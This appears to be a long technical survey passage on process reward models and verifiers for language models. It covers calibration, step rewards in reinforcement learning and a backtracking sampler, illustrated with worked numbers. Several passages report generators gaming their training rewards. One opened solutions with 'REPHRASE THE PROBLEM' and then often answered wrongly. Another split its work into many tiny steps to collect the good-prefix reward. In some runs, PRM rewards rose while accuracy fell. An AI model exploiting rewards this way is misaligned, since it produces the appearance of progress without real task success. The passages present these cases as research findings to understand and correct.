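With the original scores, the rule allowed an average of 1.04 attempts per problem, so it gained nothing over a single attempt. The average was the same for all six generators because the PRM scored each problem before the generator had written anything. With corrected scores, the generators used 23% to 64% of the maximum 64 attempts and were 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than with all 64.

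On AIME, the method saved at most 9% of the attempts. The accuracy figures for AIME are hard to interpret because something other than the number of attempts must differ between the adaptive and fixed measurements. Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 attempts on every problem under the adaptive rule, yet its reported accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 0% for the fixed 64 attempts.

### When the order is enough

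Choosing the best of several candidates requires only that the scores rank them correctly. Park and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the true success probabilities gives the same ranking. Their three PRMs show that good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking. ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated from the start, but using it to choose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 62.8%, from 75.6% for a single attempt. Using the badly calibrated Qwen PRM instead raised accuracy to 86.4%.

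The argument holds for single scores but not for averages over steps, which many systems use to rank whole solutions. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.6 and 0.6. The second has the higher average. Squaring every score preserves the order of the individual scores, but the averages become 0.425 and 0.36, so the first solution now has the higher average.

Ranking partial outputs correctly within each problem is not enough for one threshold to work across problems. Moving the threshold can compensate for a distortion that is the same everywhere, but if scores are inflated on hard problems and accurate on easy ones, no single threshold works for both. Setting a budget requires the scores themselves to be accurate, as the formula for n shows.

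Sampling from the conditioned distribution, which weights each candidate token by v, requires correct ratios between scores. This is a stronger requirement than correct order but a weaker one than correct values. If two equally likely tokens have true values of 0.8 and 0.4, the sampler should choose the first token two thirds of the time. Halving both scores changes nothing, because the common factor cancels. But if the verifier scores the tokens 0.95 and 0.85, the sampler chooses the first only 53% of the time, even though the order is right.

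### Predicting a range

The two prefixes that both scored 0.5 needed different numbers of attempts, which a single score can't show. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a PRM called BetaPRM to predict a Beta distribution over v, with mean μ and concentration κ. Its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). At μ = 0.5, a κ of 2 makes every value of v between 0 and 1 equally plausible, while a κ of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.05.

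The training data record how many of 16 rollouts succeeded from each prefix. An ordinary PRM would treat 4 successes as an exact label of 0.25. BetaPRM is instead trained to assign the observed count a high probability, which allows for chance variation among rollouts. A high κ indicates confidence in the estimate of v, not that v is high or that the prefix is completable.

On problems with images, BetaPRM beat an ordinary PRM at choosing among 16 solutions by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. Li and colleagues also use the predicted range to decide when to stop sampling. They stop once the best candidate is reliably ahead, and until then they generate new continuations from uncertain prefixes. This used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions.

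In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) instead correct an existing PRM. They object that quantile regression fixes the quantiles in advance and can produce impossible results, such as a 90% quantile below the 80% quantile. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. In one dimension, the best map preserves the order of points, so a map learned this way gives valid quantiles at every level. The map also takes the PRM's internal representation of the prefix as input, so its shape can vary by prefix.

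The number of attempts needed then depends on the whole distribution of v. If all values of v are equally plausible, the chance that n attempts all fail is 1/(n + 1), so a 99% chance of success requires 99 attempts. If v were known to equal the mean of that distribution, 0.5, 7 attempts would be enough.

With the Qwen PRM and the same six generators, the method reduced the Brier score by an average of 43.6% on MATH problems and 65.9% on AIME, compared with 24.7% and 46.9% for quantile regression. It reduced ECE by 69.5% on MATH and 51.6% on AIME, compared with 47.1% and 25.2% for quantile regression.

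Optimal transport's lead over quantile regression is less certain than it appears from these figures. The MATH results include problems used for training. Ma and colleagues also compared it with their own version of quantile regression, which adds one layer to an otherwise unchanged PRM, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM itself. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues' version had an ECE of 0.433 and optimal transport had 0.423, while Park and colleagues reported 0.069 for theirs. The two papers' figures for the uncorrected PRM also differ, at 0.770 and 0.508, so the measurements aren't directly comparable. But the results don't show that optimal transport beats Park and colleagues' original method.

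### Unfamiliar prefixes and other generators

Botta and colleagues expect a trained verifier's accuracy to depend on how far a prefix is from its training data. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from a change of generator. Let r be the score, q₁ the success probability of the generator that produced the training rollouts, and q₂ that of the generator in use. Then

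r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

If r is 0.75, q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.5, the score r is 0.25 too high as an estimate of q₂. The score is 0.05 below the PRM's training target, q₁, and q₂ is 0.3 below q₁ because the generator changed. Better training on the same labels can reduce only the 0.05 error.

They measured both parts on problems with images. When the rollouts came from the same source as the training labels, errors on familiar kinds of problems varied but were centred on zero. Errors were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the rollouts, scores were too high even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones.

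Their remedy, BayesianPRM, attaches 20 small scoring networks to one language model. Another network learns how much weight to give each of the 20 for a given prefix. A final step then favours low scores by multiplying each weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that network's score. If two equally weighted networks give 0.9 and 0.7, the lower one ends up with 98% of the weight and the final score is about 0.70.

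The table gives averages over four collections of problems, with InternVL3-8B as the generator. The last column is the accuracy when each PRM chose among 16 solutions.

| PRM | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM's scores were less well calibrated than the ordinary PRM's, but it chose slightly better solutions. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their correction only lowers scores. If the scores were already too low for a generator stronger than the one behind the training labels, the correction would make them less accurate. The right strength of the correction also varies between datasets.

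In a separate comparison, the fifth of the training data reserved for calibration was relabelled with rollouts from InternVL3-8B itself. With these labels from the right generator, BayesianPRM's Brier score fell by 0.050 to 0.123, a larger difference than the 0.036 that separated it from the ordinary PRM before the relabelling. Quantile regression with the same data scored 0.167. Temperature scaling and two other simple corrections scored between 0.237 and 0.279, worse than the uncorrected PRM in the table, which had somewhat more training data.

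## What changes when the verdict is used as a reward in training?

A verifier can also help train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several solutions to a problem, a program computes a reward for each, and an update makes the tokens of solutions with higher rewards more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the outcome, with 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one.

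Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, scores each solution in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the solution gets that score as its credit. GRPO therefore reinforces a wrong step in a successful solution along with the rest, and if every solution in the group fails, the generator learns nothing. Step rewards are meant to solve both problems by giving different steps different credit. A step's credit is usually its own reward plus all later ones, but some methods count only its own.

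### Raw scores and changes in scores

The five-step solution from earlier leaves out a number in step 3 and corrects the omission in step 4. Suppose its success probability v is 0.6 before the first step. The verdict here uses the strict constraint set, which contains only solutions without a wrong step.

| After step | v | Change in v | Strict verdict | Change in verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
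| 2, true but useless | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, wrong | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, the correction | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, the answer | 1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.4 | +0.4 | 2 | −1 |

Adding up raw scores rewards length. A direct solution that gets the list right the first time has three steps, with values of 0.6, 0.9 and 1, which sum to 2.5. A solution that states the first total, adds ten true but useless steps and then gives a wrong answer scores 11 × 0.6 = 6.6. Adding up raw verdicts has the same flaw, because every step before the mistake adds one point.

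Changes don't have this flaw. If F₀ is the score before the first step and F_T the score after the last, the changes add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (F_T − F_{T−1}) = F_T − F₀.

The sum telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate scores cancel, so ten more useless steps would not change the total. The direct solution and the corrected one both receive 0.4, and the padded failure receives −0.6.

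This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. They proved that adding such changes to a reward leaves the best policy (here, the best generator) the same. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a related result, that the change in any policy's expected reward can serve as the step reward without altering which policy is best. Using the raw values instead can alter it. In one of the paper's examples, the policy that maximises the sum of raw values falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 1/3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

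If a step is credited with its own change in score and all later changes, the intermediate scores cancel and the credit equals F_T − F_{t−1}. The score F_{t−1} was fixed before the generator chose step t, so subtracting it doesn't favour any choice of step. When F_T is the true outcome, the average update is therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, though it may be less noisy.

The argument holds only if the reward includes every change in the score, including decreases. If a method ignored decreases, the corrected solution would earn 0.7 and the direct one 0.4, so training would reward the generator for making mistakes and then fixing them. The final score must also be correct. If it comes from a trained verifier, an incorrect solution that the verifier scores highly still earns the reward.

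### A single penalty

The verdict starts at 1 if the problem has a solution, and it can never return from 0 to 1. If the reward for each step is the change in the verdict, every step therefore gets 0 except the fatal step, which turns a completable prefix into a dead end and gets −1. The total is 0 for a valid output and −1 for an invalid one. This equals the outcome reward minus 1, but it is given at the step where the output failed instead of at the end. Steps after the fatal one are not penalized, whereas GRPO with outcome rewards penalizes them as much as the fatal step.

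In free-form reasoning, almost every unfinished prefix can be completed, so using the change in the verdict as a reward adds nothing to an outcome reward. The −1 falls on the wrong answer itself, where an outcome reward would also put it. The verdict is more informative in tasks where a mistake can be permanent, such as bracket strings, but it still gives promising and unpromising steps the same reward if both leave the output completable.

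Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model on a softer version of this penalty. For each step, the model predicts the probability h that the correct answer first becomes unreachable there, and the reward is log(1 − h). The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the correct answer is still reachable. Like the verdict, this probability cannot rise as the solution grows, so padding never raises the total reward and may lower it slightly. In their reinforcement learning runs, the rewards from existing PRMs kept rising while accuracy fell. Training with their model avoided this and worked about as well as training on checked answers.

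### When the generator improves

A verdict that depends only on the constraint set remains correct however much the generator learns, but success probabilities change as it learns. In the worked example, the generator listed the multiples correctly half of the time. If training raises this to 90%, v after step 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. A correct list then raises v by only 0.06, but a PRM trained on the old rollouts still gives it a reward of 0.3.

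A trained completability verifier doesn't have outdated labels in this sense, though an improved generator may write prefixes that are unfamiliar to it.

### Progress measured with another model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) reward each step for its progress, which is how much it changes the probability of success under a separate policy, the prover. They multiply this progress by a weight and add it to the credit from the outcome reward. Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If it also got credit for later progress, the prover's scores would cancel and only the outcome would matter.

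The prover has to differ from the generator being trained. The outcome reward already favours steps according to how much they raise the generator's chance of success, so adding the generator's own progress makes the update larger without changing its average direction. Very weak and very strong provers don't show much progress at any step, because they fail or succeed, respectively, from almost every prefix.

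One convenient prover samples K solutions from the generator and picks the best. With a perfect answer checker, its success probability is 1 − (1 − v)^K, which is also the formula for hard labels. The table shows how much this prover's success probability differs between two alternative steps, for a weak generator and a strong one.

| K | Steps that lead to v = 0.02 and v = 0.10 | Steps that lead to v = 0.5 and v = 0.7 |
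|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |

Increasing K helps the weak generator but removes the training signal for the strong one. As K grows without limit, the prover's success probability approaches the generator-relative verdict, which is 1 for both steps in each pair. The verdict therefore has the same problem as a strong prover when used as a training signal.

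Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one idealised update improves the generator. The bound increases with the variance of the prover's progress across the generator's possible steps, and with how well that progress agrees with the generator's own progress. The bound doesn't depend on the prover's overall success rate, so a weak prover can improve a stronger generator.

The first test of the idea used a toy task with exact scores, in which the generator had to produce a hidden sequence. With a prover of medium strength, training reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 iterations, while training with the outcome reward alone needed more than 10,000. Provers outside a middle range of strength gave no benefit.

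Progress can also guide search. Suppose a beam holds two prefixes with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. One step lowers the first to 0.55, and another raises the second to 0.50. Ranking by success probability alone favors the step that lowered the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues ranked steps by the generator's success probability plus weighted progress. On MATH problems with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, beam search with this score was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. It reached the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation, although one passage in the paper gives 5 to 10 times. For the smallest generator, the best prover used K = 4, among values from 2 to 32. The 27-billion-parameter generator gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size.

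In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy to about 26%, roughly 7 points above training on outcomes alone. The model matched the outcome-only result in a sixth of the iterations. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 6 to 7 points, with a fivefold speed-up. These speed-ups don't count the work of training the verifiers, which took more than 300,000 labelled prefixes for each base model and about 20 rollouts per prefix.

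The smallest model was the best prover for both generators, even though both soon outperformed it. A verifier trained once on this prover's rollouts kept helping throughout training. This makes sense because the prover never changes, so its chance of success from a given prefix stays fixed, as a verdict does.

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding steps without the subtraction. When they used the initial generator's raw success probability, training reward kept rising but test accuracy soon fell. When they used the prover's, the generator learned to open its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to a wrong answer. A capable prover is likely to succeed with or without such a step, so the step's raw score is high but its progress is close to zero.

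### Does step feedback save data?

Jia and colleagues' main theorem concerns a fixed set of recorded solutions with H steps each. Process supervision records the true reward of every step, and outcome supervision records only the total. From the totals alone, a program can fit a model of the step rewards by choosing the one whose sums match best. For any new policy, the error in the average reward that this model predicts is at most proportional to

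H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of recorded solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data does. Standard methods that learn from step rewards also need an amount of data proportional to C, so outcome supervision needs no more data than they do, up to powers of H.

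This is surprising because a model could overrate one step and underrate another without changing the total. The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. Given such a state, what happens before it is independent of what happens after it, so errors in the two parts can't keep cancelling.

The coverage condition is demanding for language models. In text generation, the state is the whole prefix, so only one path leads to it, whereas many sequences of moves can lead to the same position in a board game. Jia and colleagues note that C then becomes essentially the ratio for complete outputs. If the old generator makes each of 20 decisions correctly with probability 1/2 and the new one always does, C is 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem still holds, but it requires an impractical amount of data.

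Step feedback doesn't avoid this problem when the data are fixed. Suppose the data are random strings in the earlier example of an unknown 20-bit password. With outcomes alone, the password first appears after about 1,049,000 strings on average. A verdict on every prefix only halves that to about 524,000, because a string whose first 19 bits are right is enough to identify the password.

The verdicts save far more if the generator learns between samples. Each new string can then start with the bits already known and settle at least one more, so 20 strings are enough. Jia and colleagues leave this kind of training to future work. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove an exponential gap in the number of samples needed for a simple case, where a solution consists of H two-way choices and only one path is correct. Under a standard training method, training on the outcome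 reward needs at least on the order of 2^H/H samples, while training on a reward for the correct part of a failed attempt needs at most on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a verifier that locates the first wrong choice without error.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Liu and colleagues' practical method uses a PRM only to locate the first error. In a solution with a wrong answer, the first step that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores below 0.8 counts as the error. Tokens before that step get a value of 0.5 and the rest get 0, while every token of a correct solution gets 1. The method then subtracts the group's average. Under the strict constraint set, the first error is the fatal step.

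In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% contained at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. To test whether these correct opening steps, or good prefixes, are useful, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. For eight problems, all 32 solutions failed but at least one continuation of a good prefix succeeded. This comparison favours the prefixes, because each one got 32 continuations, which allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem instead of 32.

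The PRM located the first error exactly in 63.2% of 1,700 annotated solutions with wrong answers. It placed the error too early in 25.0% and found no error in 4.5%, where the method gives no extra reward. In the remaining 7.3%, it placed the error too late, and only these cases lead to rewards for wrong steps.

The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of math problems. Liu and colleagues' method omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so GRPO without that division is the fairer baseline.

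| Training reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, standard GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Outcome, without the division | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Outcome mixed with average PRM score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Outcome plus good prefix | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The gain is 1.0 to 1.5 points over the fairer baseline. Mixing in the average PRM score did worse than using no PRM. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, so length can't be the only problem with raw scores.

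Training with the good-prefix reward also led the generator to exploit it. When every token before the first error was rewarded, the generator split its work into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the error. In one example, it used 26 steps for a problem that otherwise took four. Rewarding changes in the verdict would not encourage this, because their total depends only on the outcome, whereas under the good-prefix reward a failed solution with a good beginning keeps its 0.5. To reduce the splitting, Liu and colleagues withhold the reward from the last part of the good prefix, equal in length to the prompt. This largely stopped the splitting and raised average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4% to 35.4%. Reward values from 0.3 to 0.7 worked about equally well, but at 0.9 accuracy fell to 33.0%, below standard GRPO.

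### Learning prefix values from outcomes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, estimate success probabilities without step labels or extra rollouts. They label every prefix of a sampled solution with that solution's outcome, as Uesato and colleagues did for their outcome reward model. A prefix's score compares the probabilities that two language models, one being trained and one fixed, assign to it. Earlier models of this type, called implicit PRMs, were trained to fit only the complete solution's score, which did not determine how that score should be divided among the steps.

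Training on every prefix helped most with small models. With Qwen3-0.6B, it gave an F1 score of 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 25.4 for an earlier implicit PRM and 27.8 for a model trained on pairs of solutions. With Qwen3-8B, it gave 45.6, compared with 42.2 and 42.4 respectively.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues combined the outcome reward with changes in the score. They also tested a version that updates the probabilities of likely next tokens the generator didn't sample, since the score model can rate those too. The table gives average accuracy on five collections of mathematics problems.

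| Generator | Outcome only | With changes in score | With unsampled tokens too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The gains are clear for the Qwen models and slight for the Llama models. It is less clear that the changes in score measure progress. Across 2,500 candidate tokens, the correlation between the change in score and the outcome of one rollout was 0.02, about what chance alone could produce. But even perfect scores would give a correlation of only about 0.04 if single tokens typically shift v by 0.02 and about half of the rollouts succeed.

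Because the score depends on the current generator, Gao and colleagues retrain the score model during reinforcement learning. When they did this without correction on Llama-3.2-1B, the score model's accuracy fell towards chance, and the generator performed worse than one trained with a frozen score model. They attribute this to unbalanced data, since nearly all solutions to an easy problem are right and nearly all solutions to a hard one are wrong. Their correction gives more weight to the rarer outcome and adjusts the score's decision boundary to each problem's success rate. With Qwen3-0.6B, it raised the generator's final accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

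## How do verifier errors build up, and what can backtracking repair?

A sampler acts on each of the verifier's verdicts before it gets the next one, so an early mistake can affect the whole output. A false rejection rules out valid outputs, and a false acceptance leaves the sampler with a partial output that cannot be completed. After a false acceptance, a sampler that never erases accepted tokens will either redraw the next token forever or, if the verifier keeps missing the mistake, finish an invalid output.

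Even low error rates add up over many steps. If a verifier has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the probability that it makes no errors in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.004%. Real errors tend to cluster on similar prefixes, so these figures are only a guide.

Backtracking can't repair false rejections, because a deterministic verifier that rejects a prefix once will reject it every time. If the verifier wrongly rejects a random 1% of completable prefixes, about 63% of valid 100-token outputs become unreachable, however long the sampler runs.

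False acceptances are easier to repair. Suppose each accepted token has a 1% chance of creating a dead end, and the verifier always detects the dead end after one more token. If the sampler starts over each time, it generates about 175 tokens on average to finish a 100-token output. If it backtracks to the last prefix that can still be completed, it generates about 102. For a 1,000-token output, the averages are about 2.3 million tokens with restarts and 1,020 with backtracking.

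### Small errors in scores

A verifier that gives an estimate u(s) of the success probability v(s) can fail more subtly. A forward sampler, which never backtracks, picks each token t with probability proportional to p(t | s) × u(st), using u in place of v in the weighting described earlier. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which modest errors in u ruin the result.

In the first, the generator picks a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and an output is valid if it contains no c. The scores are exact except that they are too high by a constant factor, say 1.1, whenever the latest token is a. The forward sampler then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

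This bias is small at each position, but its effect grows with length because the excess of a's is proportional to the length, while the random variation in their number is proportional only to the square root of the length. The table gives approximate total variation distances from the conditioned distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Length | Expected number of a's | Correct number | Standard deviation | Distance |
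|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,600 | 838 | 800 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.98 |

Every output is still valid, because the verifier scores any prefix containing a c as 0. The error matters only to someone who needs the outputs to have the right relative frequencies.

In the second example, the generator flips a fair coin for each bit, and the target probability of an output is proportional to e raised to the number of ones, so each bit should be 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier scores each prefix with the exact value of the prefix one bit shorter. These scores are always within a factor of two of the correct values, but they are the same for both choices of the next bit, so the forward sampler flips a fair coin, as if it had no verifier.

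The errors compound because the scores are inconsistent with each other. True success probabilities have an averaging property, in which the value of a prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions. The estimates in the first example violate this property, since the average estimate for the extensions of a prefix ending in b is 5% higher than the estimate for the prefix itself. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward, the forward sampler's error doesn't grow with length. They suggest this is one reason implicit value models, whose form guarantees the averaging property, seem to guide token choices better than models trained by ordinary regression.

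Forward sampling can also work if the errors are very small. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds its total variation distance from the target distribution by e^(2B)/2 times the square root of the summed mean squared errors. Here each score is the logarithm of a value, and the final reward lies between −B and B. With B = 1 and a typical error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound is 0.37. With B = 10, e^(2B)/2 is about 240 million, so the bound is useless for errors of that size. The result doesn't cover yes-or-no constraints, because the logarithm of 0 is not finite.

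### A random walk on the prefix tree

In the second example, the missing information arrives one token later, and a sampler that can go back can still use it. Rohatgi and colleagues propose such a sampler, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). Unlike the earlier heuristic with its fixed quota and stride, VGB decides at random, at every step, whether to erase a token. It starts at the empty prefix, and each step from a prefix s follows these rules:

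- With probability 1/2, stay at s.
- Otherwise, choose between adding a token and erasing the last one. Adding token t has weight p(t | s) × u(st), erasing has weight u(s), and the probabilities are proportional to the weights.

At the empty prefix the walk can only add a token, and at a complete output it can only erase one. If an outcome verifier is available, it gives complete outputs their true score of 1 or 0. The walk is sometimes allowed to stay in place because it would otherwise alternate between prefixes of even and odd length and never settle into a stable distribution.

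For a concrete run, take the earlier task in which three fair coin flips must include at least one 0. Suppose all scores are exact except u(11), which is 0.8 instead of 0.5. When the walk moves, its probabilities are:

| Current prefix | Erase a bit | Add 0 | Add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | – | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 1 | – | – |

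A run might go from the empty prefix to 1, then to 11, back to 1, on to 10 and finally to 101. The inflated score makes the walk too likely to enter 11, but also too likely to erase back to 1. With the correct score, it would erase from 11 half of the time.

These two effects cancel exactly in the long run. The walk crosses the link between s and st equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the generator's probability of writing st times u(st). A complete output y has only one link, so the walk's time there is proportional to p(y) if y is valid and is 0 otherwise. The walk's time at complete outputs therefore follows the conditioned distribution, whatever the scores of unfinished prefixes are. In the example, each of the seven valid strings gets 1/7 of that time.

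In the late-score example, the walk erases a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41. The scores therefore affect whether a bit is kept, even though they could not be used to choose it.

The walk is slow even when the verifier's scores are exact. Erasing then has the same total weight as adding a token, so the walk moves up and down at random and takes on the order of D² steps to reach depth D. A forward sampler with the same scores needs only D steps.

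VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They studied problems such as drawing a random solution of a logical formula, given a program that only roughly counts the solutions. Their walk avoided the build-up of counting errors from one choice to the next that occurred in an earlier method from 1986. Their setting corresponds to a uniform generator and a yes-or-no constraint, where approximate counts and approximate success probabilities are equivalent.

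### How accurate the scores have to be

Theorem 4.1, the stronger guarantee for VGB, assumes that an outcome verifier scores complete outputs exactly and that the ratio u(s)/v(s) lies between 1/R and R for every unfinished prefix s. After on the order of D² × R⁴ × log(1/δ) steps, ignoring further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a complete output with probability at least 1/(8RD). Given that it is, the output's distribution is within total variation distance δ of the conditioned distribution. R can stay fixed at 2 or even 10 as outputs get longer. A larger R slows the walk but doesn't limit its accuracy.

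If the walk stops at an unfinished prefix, the sampler has to run it again, which raises the total to about D³ steps. A variant from a 2010 paper by Hayes and Sinclair stays longer at complete outputs, which brings the total back to about D². At each step, the sampler also has to score every possible next token, or a sample of them if the vocabulary is large.

Theorem 4.2 replaces the bound on every prefix with two averages at each length. When prefixes come from the conditioned distribution, the average of u/v and the average of v/u must both be at most R. The theorem doesn't need an outcome verifier, but the bound on the number of steps grows to about D⁵ × R⁶/δ⁴, and the guarantee is weaker. Except for outputs with a total target probability of at most δ, VGB produces each output at least δ/(48DR²) times as often as the target distribution would. For D = 100, R = 2 and δ = 0.1, an output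 could be 192,000 times too rare. That is still far better than an exponential shortfall, and an outcome verifier can then select a valid output from many samples. With F as the largest shortfall, the number of samples needed is on the order of F. (The paper's formula has 1/F, but its proof requires F.)

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that several more natural assumptions are too weak for any efficient sampler:

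- **The ratios are accurate on average over the generator's own outputs.** Suppose half of the target probability lies on one 40-bit string that starts with 20 zeros. A fair-coin generator writes those zeros about once in a million attempts, so scores that contain no information about the other 20 bits can still look almost perfect on average.
- **The difference between u and v is small.** If only one 40-bit string is valid, its success probability under fair coin flips is at most about one in a million during the first 20 bits. A score of 0 is then nearly correct for every prefix up to that length, but gives no guidance.
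- **The mean squared error of the logarithm of the score is small.** A sampler without an outcome verifier can then miss a constant fraction of the target almost completely. This remains true if the error is small both on the generator's outputs and on the target's.

The first two cases matter in practice, because regression on rollouts from the generator naturally controls this kind of average error.

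### Scores at dead ends

Theorem 4.1 allows large errors in the estimated probability of success, but no errors about whether success is possible. At a dead end v is 0, so u must be exactly 0 to be within any factor of it. At every prefix that the generator can complete, u must be positive. Checking whether u is above 0 would therefore show without error whether the generator can complete a prefix.

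The paper's trained verifiers don't meet this condition when there are dead ends, because they end in a sigmoid, which always returns a number above 0. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that for one of their tasks, the ratio can be infinite and neither assumption strictly holds.

Theorem 4.2 is false if read literally, because its averages run only over prefixes of valid outputs. Those prefixes are never dead ends, so the verifier could give dead ends any score. Suppose the only valid output is a string of 20 zeros, the generator flips fair coins, and the verifier is exact on completable prefixes but scores every dead end at 1. The averages are perfect, with R = 1, but from the empty prefix the walk picks the correct first bit only about once in 524,000 moves. Each additional bit of length roughly doubles that number.

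The assumption therefore has to cover dead ends. In the proof of a related result, the paper does this by rewriting the average of u/v as an average over all prefixes the generator writes. The condition then becomes that, at each length, the average score of these prefixes is at most R × v₀, where v₀ is the success probability of the empty prefix. With exact scores, that average equals v₀.

This reading also explains the factor in the guarantee. One average caps the total weight of the walk at 2DR × v₀, so in the long run a valid output y gets at least u(y)/(2DR) times its target probability. The other average ensures that u(y) is at least δ/R for all but a fraction δ of the target. Combining the two bounds gives a factor of δ/(2DR²), which differs from the theorem's only in the constant.

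How low a dead end's score must be thus depends on how often the generator succeeds. Suppose half of its prefixes of some length are dead ends, each with a score of 0.05, and the other scores are exact. If the generator succeeds 1% of the time, the average score is 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.035, so R is 0.035/0.01 = 3.5. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the same dead-end scores make R about 25,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

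Wrongly giving a prefix a score of 0 is worse than wrongly giving it a positive score. If the verifier gives a score of 0 to even one prefix of a valid output, the average of v/u is infinite, and the walk can never reach that output. Adding a small constant to every score avoids this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if all errors are at most a fraction η of v₀, adding η × v₀ to each score makes the scores satisfy the average-case assumption with R = 1 + 2η. Using this correction requires knowing v₀, at least roughly.

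### VGB in experiments

Unlike the theoretical algorithm, the implementation stops at the first complete output it reaches, which saves time but can bias the result. In the three-bit example, the string 110 should have probability 0.143. The forward sampler produces it with probability 0.190 and this version of VGB with probability 0.168, so VGB with early stopping removes only about half of the forward sampler's error.

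The paper's parity task uses trained verifiers to test what happens when scores become informative late. Each output consists of 8 to 10 blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block shows whether the earlier bits in that block were acceptable. Before that bit, the correct score depends on a parity, which neural networks learn slowly. A forward sampler that doesn't know the parity has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten blocks right. Partway through training, when the verifier had learned the easy positions but not the hard ones, VGB found valid outputs faster than the forward sampler, and its advantage grew with length.

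In a test on nested brackets, Rohatgi and colleagues gave a small transformer a 16-bracket prefix of a kind that was rare in its training data. The table shows results for 3,000 completions by each method, without an outcome verifier. Each step adds or erases one token, and the total for best-of-n includes the tokens of every candidate. The last column divides the steps by the accuracy to give the average number of steps per correct completion.

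| Method | Accuracy | Different correct completions | Steps | Steps per correct completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 | 607 |
| Forward sampler | 58.0% | 132 | 17 | 29 |
| Best of 4 for each token | 86.8% | 79 | 68 | 78 |
| Best of 8 for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 | 139 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 | 422 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 | 81 |

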